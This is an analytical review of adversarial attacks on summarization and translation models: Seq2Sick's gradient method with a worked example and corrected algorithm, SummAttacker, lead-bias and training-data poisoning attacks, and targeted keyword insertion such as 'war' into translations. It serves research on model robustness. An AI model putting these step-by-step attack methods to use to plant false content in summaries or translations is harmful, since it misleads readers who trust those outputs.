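**Group lasso**, the penalty weighted by $\lambda_1$, limits how many words change. Attacks on images often penalise the squared length of the change, which barely penalises small changes. Moving a word's embedding by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to a squared penalty, so nearly every word moves a little, and many become different words after rounding. With group lasso, the same move adds 0.01, so a word moves only if this lowers the attack loss by more than the penalty. Each group is the whole embedding of one word, because changing even one coordinate changes the word.

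**Gradient regularization**, weighted by $\lambda_2$, penalises vectors that are far from every real word, because rounding them to the nearest word changes them the most.

### One step by hand

Suppose the embeddings have only two coordinates, the step size $\eta$ is 1, and $\lambda_1$ is 1. The attacker starts from the unchanged sentence "Polizei hilft ihm", so every $\delta_i$ is zero. The backward pass gives one gradient for each source word. Gradient regularization is zero here because all three vectors are embeddings of real words, so the calculation leaves it out.

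| Source word | Embedding | Gradient | After gradient step | After group lasso | New point | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polizei | (0, 4) | (0.3, −0.4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | Polizei |
| hilft | (1, 1) | (−1.6, −1.2) | (1.6, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.8, 1.6) | verhaftet |
| ihm | (4, 0) | (0, −1.4) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 0.4) | (4, 0.4) | ihm |

The gradient points in the direction of the loss's fastest increase, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction. For "hilft" this gives a change of (1.6, 1.2), which has length 2. Group lasso then shortens each change by $\eta\lambda_1 = 1$, or sets it to zero if its length is 1 or less. The change to "hilft" shrinks to length 1, and the change to "Polizei", which had length 0.5, becomes zero.

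The last operation finds the word nearest to each new point. If "verhaftet" (arrests) has the embedding (2, 1.5), it is 0.22 from the new point for "hilft", while "hilft" is 1 away, so "verhaftet" replaces it. If "ihr" (her) is at (4, 1.5), the new point for "ihm" is 1.1 from "ihr" but only 0.4 from "ihm", so "ihm" stays. The next step starts again from (4, 0), so the move of 0.4 is lost. The same thing will happen again unless replacing "hilft" has changed the gradient for "ihm".

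The method picks the word closest to the new point, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues' ranking picks the word with the largest estimated effect. This effect is estimated by multiplying the gradient by the change in the embedding. The predicted fall in the loss is 2.2 for "verhaftet" and would be 5.6 for "sprengt" (blows up) if "sprengt" were at (3, 3). The method would still choose "verhaftet", because "sprengt" would be further from the new point, at a distance of 1.84. Preferring close words makes sense because the estimate becomes less reliable over longer distances, but the search can miss a more effective word that is slightly further away.

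Even if this edit puts "arrest" in the output, it isn't a valid adversarial example. "Polizei verhaftet ihm" is ungrammatical because the verb needs "ihn", but "Police arrest him" is still the right translation. The objective has no term that rules out source words with the same meaning as the keyword, and such words may well be the easiest way to raise the keyword's logit. Ebrahimi and colleagues' vocabulary rule would have blocked this edit.

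### Correcting the printed algorithm

A program that follows the published algorithm line by line would not work. The algorithm adds the gradient, although the objective is to minimise the loss. In the example, this would move "hilft" towards (−0.6, −0.2) before any shortening, the direction that makes "arrest" and "bomb" less likely. The 2020 version also sets each change to zero just before testing whether it is long enough to keep, so the test always fails and the search loses its earlier edits at every step. An earlier printing sets the change to zero after the test, which makes sense if it applies only to changes that are too short.

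The steps below correct these errors and use the standard order for a method of this kind, with the gradient step before the shortening.

1. Run the decoder on the current source. Stop if the output meets the goal.
2. Calculate the loss $L$, using a mask that exempts each keyword from its own block, and find its gradient $g_i$ for every source word.
3. Take a step against the gradient: $u_i = \delta_i - \eta g_i$.
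4. Shorten each change: $v_i = \max\left(0,\, 1 - \eta\lambda_1 / \|u_i\|_2\right) u_i$, with $v_i = 0$ if $u_i = 0$.
5. Replace each source word with the word nearest to $x_i + v_i$, update $\delta_i$ to match, and return to step 1.

The stopping rule in step 1 is also an addition to the printed algorithm, which runs for a fixed number of rounds and returns the last sentence, even if an earlier sentence met the goal and a later edit undid that.

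Neither the printed algorithm nor these steps include a separate calculation for gradient regularization. Cheng and colleagues say that its gradient is easy to compute, since it involves only the nearest word, and an attacker could add this gradient to $g_i$. But its effect there is unclear, because after each rounding every vector is exactly on a word, so the distance to the nearest word is zero and the penalty doesn't move the vector. The penalty can have an effect only if the program calculates it between the gradient step and the rounding. It also can't change which final sentence is best, because it is zero for every sentence made of real words.

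Each round needs only one backward pass, and most of the computation goes into finding the nearest words. With 30 source words and a vocabulary of 50,000, for example, an exact search compares 1.5 million pairs of vectors per round. Cheng and colleagues suggest approximate search to speed this up.

Ready-made software for repeating these experiments may use a different search. TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models, has a recipe named after Seq2Sick with the non-overlapping goal, but it is a black-box version that replaces words by greedy search instead of using gradient descent. Its results therefore don't measure how well the method described here works.

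### What happens without each part

In the March 2018 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. The clearest result came from removing the rounding after each step. The success rate dropped to about zero on every dataset, in line with the 100 failed Gigaword sentences.

Each of the other ablations removed one of the two penalties from attacks with two keywords. The summarization attacks used Gigaword and two smaller datasets, DUC2003 and DUC2004, and the English-to-German translation attacks used Multi30k. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of source words changed.

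| Dataset | Average source length | Full method | Without group lasso | Without gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 30.1 words | 96.5%, 4.96 | 91.4%, 16.53 | 92.8%, 4.96 |
| DUC2003 | 35.5 words | 87.6%, 5.57 | 95.7%, 15.74 | 87.9%, 5.57 |
| DUC2004 | 35.6 words | 87.8%, 5.14 | 95.0%, 15.60 | 87.0%, 5.14 |
| Multi30k | 11.5 words | 91.0%, 4.0 | 100.0%, 6.4 | 91.0%, 4.1 |

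The group lasso penalty reduces the number of words the search changes. With it, the search replaced about a sixth of the words in a typical source for summaries and a third for translations, compared with around half without it. The BLEU score between the original and altered Gigaword sources was 0.523 with group lasso and 0.166 without. On three of the four datasets, the success rate was 7 to 9 points higher without the penalty, as expected when the attacker can rewrite more of the text. A success rate for this attack is therefore hard to interpret without the number of changed words. On Gigaword, the success rate was lower without the penalty, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain why.

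The evidence for gradient regularization is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues write that removing it lowers the success rate and worsens both the BLEU score and the number of changed words. In their results, removing it lowers success by 3.7 points on Gigaword, changes it by less than a point in either direction on the two DUC datasets, and makes no difference on Multi30k. The number of changed words is the same in all three summarization tests. BLEU is the same on every dataset except Gigaword, where it is higher without the penalty (0.707 compared with 0.523). One would expect near-identical results if the program calculated the penalty right after rounding, when it is always zero, but this wouldn't explain the differences on Gigaword.

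## Seq2Sick: results on summaries and translations

Cheng and colleagues attacked one model that shortens a news sentence to a headline and another that translates English into German. Both are LSTMs, recurrent networks designed to retain information over long stretches of text, and both read and write whole words. The summarization model has two layers of 500 units, and they trained it on 380,000 examples from Gigaword. They built one version with pretrained word embeddings and another with embeddings trained from scratch, but report only one set of results. They trained the translation model on 453,000 sentence pairs from European Parliament debates, news commentary and web pages.

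The summarization attacks used 1,000 sentences from Gigaword, 624 from DUC2003 and 500 from DUC2004. The translation attacks used 500 sentences from Multi30k, a set of short photo descriptions. These descriptions have little in common with parliamentary debates, and the model could mistranslate them even without an attack. For example, it translated "A child is splashing in the water" as "Ein Kind im Wasser" (a child in the water).

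For the keyword attacks, Cheng and colleagues drew random words from the output vocabulary after removing very common ones such as "a" and "the". For German, they picked nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They don't report how many different keywords they tried. Ebrahimi and colleagues rarely managed to push the 100th most likely target into a translation, and a random word will usually rank far below that.

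### Success rates and words changed

In the table, BLEU compares the altered source with the original, so a high score means the attack left most of the text unchanged. The last column gives the average number of changed words divided by the average length of the source.

| Dataset | Goal | Success | BLEU of the source | Words changed | Share of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Non-overlapping | 86.0% | 0.828 | 2.17 | 7% |
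| Gigaword | One keyword | 99.8% | 0.801 | 2.04 | 7% |
| Gigaword | Two keywords | 96.5% | 0.523 | 4.96 | 16% |
| Gigaword | Three keywords | 43.0% | 0.413 | 8.86 | 29% |
| DUC2003 | Non-overlapping | 85.2% | 0.774 | 2.90 | 8% |
| DUC2003 | One keyword | 99.6% | 0.782 | 2.25 | 6% |
| DUC2003 | Two keywords | 87.6% | 0.457 | 5.57 | 16% |
| DUC2003 | Three keywords | 38.3% | 0.376 | 9.35 | 26% |
| DUC2004 | Non-overlapping | 84.2% | 0.816 | 2.50 | 7% |
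| DUC2004 | One keyword | 99.6% | 0.773 | 2.21 | 6% |
| DUC2004 | Two keywords | 87.8% | 0.421 | 5.1 | 14% |
| DUC2004 | Three keywords | 37.4% | 0.340 | 9.3 | 26% |
| Multi30k (translation) | Non-overlapping | 89.4% | 0.349 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Multi30k (translation) | One keyword | 100.0% | 0.705 | 1.8 | 16% |
| Multi30k (translation) | Two keywords | 91.0% | 0.303 | 4.0 | 35% |
| Multi30k (translation) | Three keywords | 69.6% | 0.205 | 5.3 | 46% |

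Attacks with one keyword almost always succeeded. Their goal is very different from that of the push attacks by Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose result looks like the opposite. A push attack has to put the new word in one particular position and leave the rest of the translation intact. With Seq2Sick, the keyword can appear anywhere, and the attack counts as a success even if the rest of the output is nonsense. Seq2Sick can also put any word into the source, including a synonym of the keyword.

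With one keyword, the keyword attack succeeded more often than the non-overlapping attack on all four datasets and needed fewer changed words, although Cheng and colleagues describe it as the more challenging attack. With two keywords, it still succeeded more often on every dataset but needed more changes. Making one word the highest-scoring choice at some position in the output seems to be easier than displacing the original word at every position.

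The attack on summaries becomes much less reliable at the third keyword. If each keyword succeeded independently at the Gigaword rate of 99.8%, three would succeed together 99.4% of the time, but the actual rate is 43.0%. Headlines have few positions, and three random words rarely belong in the same headline. Each extra keyword also requires changing more words than the one before. On Gigaword, the first took about two changed words, the second another 2.9 and the third another 3.9.

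The attack with three keywords succeeded more often in translation than in summarization, at 69.6%, but it replaced an average of 5.3 of 11.5 source words, which comes close to writing a new sentence. Translation probably also suits this attack better because a translator is supposed to render every source word, while a summarizer drops most of them, so a word the attacker puts in the source is more likely to reach the output.

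The paper's abstract claims high success rates from changing "less than 3 words". This holds in seven of the table's sixteen rows, those for one keyword on any dataset and for the non-overlapping attack on summaries, but not for two or three keywords or for the non-overlapping attack on translation. Even in those seven rows, the number of changed words is an average, so some sentences needed more changes.

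### Different at every position

Cheng and colleagues counted a non-overlapping attack as successful if the new output differed from the original at every word position. This test is weak because "Today the police help him" passes against "The police help him today", even though the two sentences use the same words. TextAttack makes the same comparison in its version of Seq2Sick.

An attack can also succeed by adding one word to the front of the output. If an edit turned the summary "milosevic orders army back to barracks" into "yesterday milosevic orders army back to barracks", the attack would count as a complete success, even though the two headlines have a BLEU score of 0.81 against each other.

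None of the published examples is that extreme, but most of them share words with the original output. The table lists six.

| Edit to the source | Original summary | New summary | Words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| "asia" → "lynn" | asia 's leaders are a man of the world | a vision for the world | a, the, world |
| "ordered" → "jean-sebastien" | milosevic orders army back to barracks | nato may not attack kosovo | none |
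| "on" → "that", "remains" → "becomes" | floods on yangtze river continue | flooding in water recedes in river | river |
| comma → "of" | egypt begins shuttle diplomacy with syria | turkey holds up its rhetoric against syria | syria |
| "reassure" → "peacocks" | russia s new prime minister says he has no plan … | new russian prime minister picks peacocks | new, prime, minister |
| "investors" → "investment" | us investors welcome thai economic reforms | u.s. investment in southeast asia to be boosted | none |

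Only two pairs have outputs that share no words, which is how Cheng and colleagues describe the goal. They don't report how many successful attacks would pass this stricter test, so the success rates of 84.2 to 86.0% are upper limits on the share of attacks that would.

A summary with entirely new words isn't necessarily wrong. In the second example, the source reports both that Milosevic ordered his army back to barracks and that he may avoid an attack by NATO. The edit damaged the first fact, and the model wrote a headline about the second. In the fourth example, the source begins with Turkey keeping up "warlike rhetoric" against Damascus, so the new headline is clumsy but accurate. A sentence of 30 words has several reasonable headlines, and an attack can switch the model from one to another without causing an error. The original output isn't always good either, and "A vision for the world"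 is arguably a better headline than the original "asia 's leaders are a man of the world".

The "peacocks" headline is clearly bad, but a person would also have trouble summarizing its altered source sentence, in which the prime minister picked an unusual way to "peacocks the nation".

### Where "police arrest" comes from

The keyword attack requires specific content in the output, so its successes should be better evidence of control. Cheng and colleagues illustrate it with the keywords "police" and "arrest". In the table, bold marks the words the attack put into the source, and ## stands for a two-digit number.

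| Altered source (part) | Original summary | New summary |
|---|---|---|
| north **detectives** is **apprehended** its fourth winter | north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages | north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages |
| **nordic detectives** said sunday they had entered **(unknown word)** | congolese rebels say they have entered (unknown word) | nordic police arrest ## in congo |
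| stayed home tuesday, **cops cops** respiratory infection | yeltsin stays home after illness | yeltsin stays home after police arrest |

In the first example, the attack put "detectives" and "apprehended" into the source, and the model shortened them to "police" and "arrest", as a summarizer should. The headline is absurd because the altered source is, so this is not a valid adversarial example.

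In the second, "police" again comes from "detectives", but the altered source mentions no arrest. The Yeltsin headline is the most convincing of the three. Its source contains "cops", which accounts for "police", but doesn't say that anyone was arrested or that this was why Yeltsin stayed at home. The headline is false, but it is fluent, and someone who read only the headline would have no reason to doubt it.

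Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted words tend to occur with the keywords in the training data. They infer that the model has learned these associations but fails to identify which parts of the source to focus on. This explains "arrest" in the Yeltsin headline well, since "cops" and "arrest" often appear in the same stories but have different meanings, though it doesn't show that using "police" for "detectives" is a mistake.

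Cheng and colleagues also write that the attack doesn't simply put the keyword into the source, but in at least one example in an appendix, it does. The original sentence is about Cambodia's opposition asking the Asian Development Bank to stop lending to a government that it "calls illegal". The attack changed six words, including replacing "illegal" with "police", and the summary then read "Cambodia 's police arrest Asian Development Bank".

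The published keyword example for translation has the same problem. The attacker wanted the German words "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits) in the translation of a sentence about two men in swim trunks jumping in the air at a beach. The search replaced "swim trunks jump" with "dog Leon comes". The new translation begins "Zwei Männer tragen Hund, der in der Luft sitzt" (roughly "Two men wear dog that sits in the air") and ends with two unknown-word markers. "Hund" is the correct translation of "dog", but "sitzt" is a real error because nothing in the altered English is sitting. The attack also damaged the rest of the translation, which was originally fluent.

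Cheng and colleagues picked these few examples themselves, so we can't tell from them what share of the successes were real errors. But the success rates also count getting "police" from "detectives" and "arrest" from "cops" as successes, and a 99.8% success rate for one keyword is much less surprising if the search can find a near-synonym for almost any keyword.

### Did the edits preserve the meaning?

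Cheng and colleagues ran two checks on the altered sources. For the first, they gave 500 sentences from DUC2003 to an online sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. The attack changed the result for 11 sentences (2.2%). They take this as evidence that nearly all the altered sentences kept their meaning.

Sentiment is a very coarse measure of meaning. A sentence about chronic food shortages is just as gloomy when "north korea" becomes "north detectives". Changing "Paris" to "London" or "him" to "her" wouldn't change the sentiment either. DUC2003 sentences average 35.5 words, so replacing a few words will often leave the overall tone the same, even if the content changes. Cheng and colleagues also don't state which attack produced the 500 sentences, even though changing two words is a much smaller edit than changing nine.

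The second check used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A perplexity of 102 means that the model gives each word, on average, a probability of 1 in 102.

| Source text | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102.02 | 121.09 |
| After a non-overlapping attack | 114.02 | 149.15 |
| After a one-keyword attack | 159.54 | 199.01 |
| After a two-keyword attack | 352.12 | 384.80 |

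Cheng and colleagues conclude that the altered sentences keep the original syntactic structure. The perplexity scores for non-overlapping attacks are at least compatible with that conclusion. The two-keyword attacks are hard to reconcile with it, because they more than tripled perplexity on both datasets. Cheng and colleagues give no perplexity score for three keywords.

Perplexity also makes the damage look smaller than it is, because it averages over every word in the text and the attack leaves most of them unchanged. A rough calculation can assign the whole increase to the changed words. For two keywords on DUC2003, with 5.57 changes in 35.5 words, it gives

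$$\left(\frac{352.12}{102.02}\right)^{35.5/5.57} \approx 2{,}700$$

so each replacement made the sentence about 2,700 times less probable. The same calculation gives about 1,200 for one keyword and only 4 for the non-overlapping attack. Seq2Sick seems to disrupt a sentence far less when any different output will do than when it has to bring in a particular word.

Neither check tests whether the new output is wrong for the new source. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) argues that an edit reveals a weakness only if it doesn't legitimately change the expected output, and that most research on such attacks had ignored this. In experiments with untargeted attacks on translation models, it found that existing methods may not preserve the source's meaning. It also found that adding constraints to the attacks can preserve more of the meaning while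 still changing much of the output. Translation models therefore have real weaknesses, but Seq2Sick's success rates don't distinguish them from ordinary responses to a changed source.

### Are sequence models more robust than image classifiers?

Although their attacks have high success rates, Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers. They point out that an attacker can make an image classifier output a chosen label almost 100% of the time with changes nobody can see. Forcing a sequence model to write one particular sentence is much harder, and they believe some sentences are impossible to produce. People also notice a replaced word more easily than a slightly changed pixel.

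Both observations are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The comparison of outputs uses an easy goal for images, producing one of 10 or 1,000 labels, and an extremely strict one for text, producing an exact sentence. Getting one random keyword into the output is a fairer equivalent of getting one chosen label, and Seq2Sick got the keyword in at least 99.6% of the time.

A huge output space also makes a model easier to disturb. Cheng and colleagues write that Seq2Sick can easily reach a 100% success rate if any change in the output counts. They also report that HotFlip, the earlier method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, could change the output for 76.24% of summaries and 98.8% of translations by replacing a single word. A large output space therefore helps or hinders the attacker depending on the goal, so it isn't a reason to call the model robust in general.

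In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2019) searched for inputs that would make dialogue models produce exact malicious sentences. They found inputs for which the models gave a large probability to many of these sentences. Their inputs didn't have to stay close to a given text, so this doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues' claim about small edits. But it suggests that a model can produce a sentence even if a particular search fails to find an input that triggers it.

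The argument about visible edits is stronger. Any English reader would notice something wrong with "North detectives is apprehended its fourth winter." But this protects people only if someone reads the source, and people use translators and summarizers largely to avoid reading it, as in the "good morning" arrest. The visibility of the edits also constrains the attacker without making the model robust, since the model still wrote "police arrest" when the words for it were out of place.

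Cheng and colleagues didn't attack an image classifier under comparable conditions, so they argue for the claim without measuring it. A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness. The 43.0% success rate for three keywords on Gigaword comes from one search method with one setting of its penalties, and another search might do better.

Cheng and colleagues also report one result for a transformer, against which the one-keyword attack had a "17% lower success rate" and a BLEU score lower by 0.13. The LSTM success rates were close to 100%, so the transformer rate was about 83% whether the difference is in percent or percentage points. The lower BLEU score means that the attack also had to change more of the source. They conclude that transformers are more robust, and suggest that the reason is their form of attention, which relates every word in a text to every other.

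This is weak evidence, since the paper covers the result in one sentence and doesn't name the task, the dataset or the size of the model. The transformer also used pieces of words as tokens, while the LSTMs used whole words, so a rare keyword might be one token for the LSTMs and three for the transformer. The attacker would then have to get all three tokens into the output in the right order, which alone could explain the lower success rate. The attack also still worked about 83% of the time, so there isn't much robustness to explain.

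### Later attacks on summarizers

Seq2Sick aimed to make chosen words appear in the output and placed few limits on its edits to the source text. Two later attacks on summarizers used more natural or more ordinary edits but had less demanding goals.

*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long et al., 2023) presents SummAttacker, which tries to make summaries worse by replacing words with close alternatives. It first finds the word that receives the most weight from the summarizer's attention, excluding names of people and places. A language model then suggests ten replacements that would fit. SummAttacker removes antonyms and very common words, then uses the gradient to choose the one that should most reduce the probability of the correct summary. Because a language model proposes the candidates, the altered text reads much better than Seq2Sick's.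 On a scale from 1 to 5, human judges gave the altered Gigaword texts 4.1 for meaning, compared with 4.4 for the originals, and 4.5 for grammar, compared with 4.7.

SummAttacker changed one word in each Gigaword text and 5% of the tokens in CNN/DM, a dataset of longer news articles. Chen, Long and colleagues tested it on four summarizers based on pretrained transformers and measured the effect with ROUGE, which scores a summary from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference summary. Of these, SSTIA lost 4.01 points in single-word ROUGE on Gigaword, and R3F lost an average of 7.33 points on CNN/DM.

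Some of this loss may not reflect real errors. If SummAttacker changes "attorney" to "barrister" and the summary repeats "barrister", the score drops because the reference has "attorney", although the summary is right. Other changes did produce serious errors. In a sentence about Barack Obama asking voters to support his government's economic policies, replacing "government" with "party" produced a summary in which he "urges voters to back gop economic policies". The GOP is the Republican Party, Obama's opponents. Chen, Long and colleagues found that "gop" occurs together with "party" six times as often as with "government", the same kind of association that led from "cops" to "arrest". SummAttacker only degrades the summary, and the attacker can't choose what replaces the correct content.

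Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, tried to keep a chosen sentence out of a summary. Summarizers tend to rely on the opening of a text (lead bias), so the attack alters the first few sentences of the first document in a set of news articles or scientific texts. In the paper's scenario, an attacker plants fabricated news in several outlets and wants to keep it out of the summaries that fact-checkers read. The attack needs no access to the model's parameters.

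Without an attack, the model BART-Large included the lead sentence in 87.4% of its summaries of news articles. Deleting characters from important words reduced this to 17.43%. The same deletions had almost no effect on the chatbots; GPT-3.5 went from 92.7% to 92.13%. The table compares these deletions with two other edits: replacing words with lookalikes made from different characters, and moving the first document to the end.

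| Model | No attack | Characters deleted | Look-alike words | First document moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 87.4% | 17.43% | 16.33% | 10.92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.7% | 92.13% | 36.6% | 21.73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 91.45% | 91.45% | 64.71% | 19.02% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 94.93% | 92.9% | 32.9% | 11.93% |

Moving the document worked best against all four models without changing a word, which is strong evidence that they depend on the order of the texts. The results for altered words are harder to interpret. Thota and Nilizadeh count an attack as successful if the *altered* sentence is missing from the summary, but they don't explain how they match the sentence to the summary. With strict matching, a summary that included the sentence with its spelling corrected would count as leaving it out.

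This attack resembles a mute attack on a whole sentence, in that the attacker chooses what to remove but not what replaces it. The rest of the summary may also get worse, since deleting characters cut BART-Large's single-word ROUGE score from 0.325 to 0.172 (here on a scale from 0 to 1).

In separate experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh changed the tone of summaries by tampering with the training data. They found the training examples with the most influence on a model and replaced the summaries in those examples with versions that had the opposite sentiment or contained toxic language. In one test, they used BART to choose the news examples and then trained another model, T5, on the altered data. T5 inverted the sentiment of 23.48% of its summaries when 10% of the training data was altered, and of 88.53% when 30% was. The attacker can control the tone of the summaries but not their exact words,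 and needs access to the data before training.

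## Inserting a keyword into transformer translations

Cheng and colleagues gave their one transformer result in a single sentence. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) tested keyword attacks on transformers in more detail in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*. They attacked two freely available Marian translation models, one English to French and the other English to German. For each language, they took 1,000 random sentences from WMT14, a standard translation test set, and tried to get one keyword into each translation. They also ran Seq2Sick on the same models for comparison.

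### What changed from Seq2Sick

Both attacks use projected gradient descent, and both let the keyword appear anywhere in the translation. At each step, the new attack picks the output position $k$ where the keyword's logit is closest to the highest one. It then tries to lower

$$-\log p_k(t) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\cos(v_i, v'_i)\right)$$

where $p_k(t)$ is the probability of keyword $t$ at that position, $n$ is the number of source tokens, and $v_i$ and $v'_i$ are the embeddings of the original and altered token $i$.

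The first term is the cross-entropy loss. With only one keyword, Seq2Sick also works on the easiest position, but its loss measures the gap between the keyword's score and the highest score of any other token rather than the keyword's probability. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues fixed the position in advance instead of letting it change, the success rate dropped sharply.

The second term penalises changes to the source. The penalty for each token is zero if the token is unchanged and grows with the angle between its old and new embeddings. Seq2Sick measures these changes in the translation model's own embeddings, which may not reflect meaning well. The new attack measures them in the embedding space of the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 and Marian split text into different tokens, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained a matrix that converts Marian's embeddings into input vectors for GPT-2. They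 trained the matrix and GPT-2 together to predict the next token in Wikipedia text. The attack uses the same space to find the nearest real token after each gradient step.

Replacing a word with one that has a similar embedding in a language model can still change the meaning. Words such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, so the model may give them similar embeddings.

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 10. If the attack fails, it runs again with a weight of 4 and then 1. Suppose an edit to a five-token sentence would raise the keyword's probability from 0.02 to 0.05, which lowers the first term by 0.92. If the new token is at a cosine distance of 0.6 from the old one, the penalty is 10 × 0.6 / 5 = 1.2, which outweighs that reduction. At a weight of 4, the penalty is only 0.48, so the edit lowers the total. The penalty for replacing a word also shrinks as the sentence gets longer.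 In a sentence of 27 tokens, about the average in these tests, it would be 0.22 even at a weight of 10.

Seq2Sick's search discards any move too small to reach another word. The new attack avoids this by keeping a list of the sentences it has already produced. If rounding would produce one of them again, the attack continues from the unrounded vectors, so small moves can add up until they reach a new word.

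### Success rates

Sadrizadeh and colleagues used as keywords the word for "war", chosen as an example of a malicious insertion, and the 2nd, 10th and 100th most likely targets. The similarity scores in the table cover only successful attacks and come from a sentence encoder, a network that compares the meanings of two texts. A score of 1 means the encoder treats the original and altered sources as identical.

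| Translation into | Keyword | Success, new attack | Success, Seq2Sick | Similarity, new attack | Similarity, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | "guerre" (war) | 99.29% | 86.68% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| French | 2nd most likely | 76.13% | 69.26% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| French | 10th most likely | 80.84% | 63.93% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| French | 100th most likely | 85.50% | 61.87% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| German | "krieg" (war) | 83.84% | 27.41% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
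| German | 2nd most likely | 78.60% | 68.66% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| German | 10th most likely | 75.25% | 61.71% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| German | 100th most likely | 80.83% | 62.58% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The new attack succeeded more often than Seq2Sick in every row and was faster, taking 8.2 seconds to insert "guerre" compared with 38.4. It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement, because Sadrizadeh and colleagues didn't test the language-model similarity, the repeated attempts and the list of earlier sentences separately. They also don't state whether Seq2Sick got repeated attempts with weaker penalties. The similarity scores provide little evidence that the language-model embeddings help, since the two attacks are within 0.02 of each other for all the ranked targets. The new attack has a clear advantage in similarity only for "guerre", and a smaller one for "krieg".

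Sadrizadeh and colleagues also report that the BLEU score against a human translation fell by 17 to 29% under the new attack and 10 to 28% under Seq2Sick. They count a larger fall as better for the attacker, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues treated damage to the rest of the sentence as a flaw in an attack. A smaller fall is better for an attacker who wants to insert "guerre" into an otherwise believable translation.

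Seq2Sick's success rate for "war" in German is 27.41%, less than half its rate for any other German target, so the problem seems to be this keyword rather than German in general. Sadrizadeh and colleagues print the keyword as "krieg", but German nouns start with a capital letter. If their program also used the lower-case form, its target was a token that a good German translation would rarely contain, except perhaps as part of a compound such as "Bürgerkrieg" (civil war). That would make it much harder to insert than "guerre". If the lower case is only a slip in the paper, the gap needs another explanation. Until someone settles this, the comparison of "guerre" and "krieg" is not evidence about which language is easier to attack.

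### Why less likely words were not harder

In the 2018 tests, targeting the 100th most likely word succeeded less than a tenth as often as targeting the second. In the new tests, the 100th succeeded more often than the second. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that success rises with $n$. This holds for French, where the rate climbs by 9 points from the 2nd to the 100th target. In German, it drops by 3 points and then rises by almost 6. Each rate is based on about 1,000 sentences, so both the German drop and the overall German difference of 2 points between the 2nd and the 100th could be due to chance.

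Seq2Sick's success rate also stayed above 60% for the 100th target, although it has neither the language-model similarity nor the other additions. The contrast with 2018 is therefore probably due to something that the two attacks share in these tests and that the 2018 attack lacked. Nobody has tested the several candidates one by one.

The most important factor is probably the choice of position. Sadrizadeh and colleagues looked at the 100th most likely word at every position and chose the position where its score was closest to that of the top word, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced one given word. The 100th candidate may be 12 points behind where the model strongly favors one word, but only 4 points behind where many continuations would make sense. In a translation with 27 positions, the attacker can usually expect to find one with such a small gap. Success drops sharply when the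 position is fixed, which supports this explanation.

Unlike the 2018 attack, the later one also doesn't have to keep the other words intact. An unlikely word usually requires bigger changes to the source, which are more likely to disturb the rest of the translation. The similarity scores are consistent with this, since in French they fall from 0.91 to 0.84 as the target words become less likely. If the test penalised changes to the rest of the translation, the success rate might well fall too.

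Finally, the later attacks can insert the English word for the keyword into the source, since they aren't limited to misspellings. This could also explain why both attacks succeeded more often with "guerre" than with any ranked French target, even though "guerre" must usually rank far below 100th. Adding "war" to the English will probably produce "guerre" in the French, whereas a ranked target may be a grammatical word or a fragment of a word, with no English equivalent to insert. Sadrizadeh and colleagues publish no example of a "guerre" attack, so it is unknown how often the search inserted "war".

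The loss functions may explain why the new attack's success *rises* in French while Seq2Sick's falls from 69.26% to 61.87%. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the keyword's logit is $p_k(t) - 1$. For a second choice with a probability of 0.45, the loss pushes the logit up with a strength of 0.55, compared with 0.999 for a word with a probability of 0.001. The similarity penalty doesn't weaken in the same way, so it can hold the search back just before a likely keyword becomes the top choice. Seq2Sick's loss pushes with constant strength until the keyword's logit exceeds all others by the chosen margin. This explanation is a guess, and the German results support it only weakly.

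### A rescue plan becomes a rescue programme

The only example Sadrizadeh and colleagues publish shows that a successful attack can mean little. In the English sentence, an Australian politician named Dutton asks for a guarantee that no money from a "rescue package" will go to "additional bureaucracy". Marian translates "rescue package" as "plan de sauvetage". The keyword is "programme", the second most likely target.

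| Source | Edit to the English | "Rescue package" in French |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | plan de sauvetage |
| New attack | "bureaucracy" → "workforc" | programme de sauvetage |
| Seq2Sick | "package" → "Programs" | programmes de sauvetage |

The new attack changed a word at the end of the source sentence, and a different word changed in the middle of the translation. Sadrizadeh and colleagues point out that this edit is less related to the keyword than Seq2Sick's, which put an English form of the keyword into the source.

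"Programme de sauvetage" is arguably just as good a translation of "rescue package" as "plan de sauvetage". The rest of the French is fine too, ending with "main-d'œuvre supplémentaire" (additional workforce), which matches the altered English apart from its missing letter. The attack therefore met its goal without causing any translation error. The politician's demand changed from one about bureaucracy to one about staff because the attack edited the English.

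Such harmless successes are probably common when the target is the model's second most likely word. The attack picks the position where the top two words are closest in probability, and a good model is most likely to give two words similar probabilities when both are acceptable. The 100th most likely word is less likely to be a synonym, so a success there should more often change the meaning. Sadrizadeh and colleagues don't report, for any rank, how many of their successes were mistranslations.

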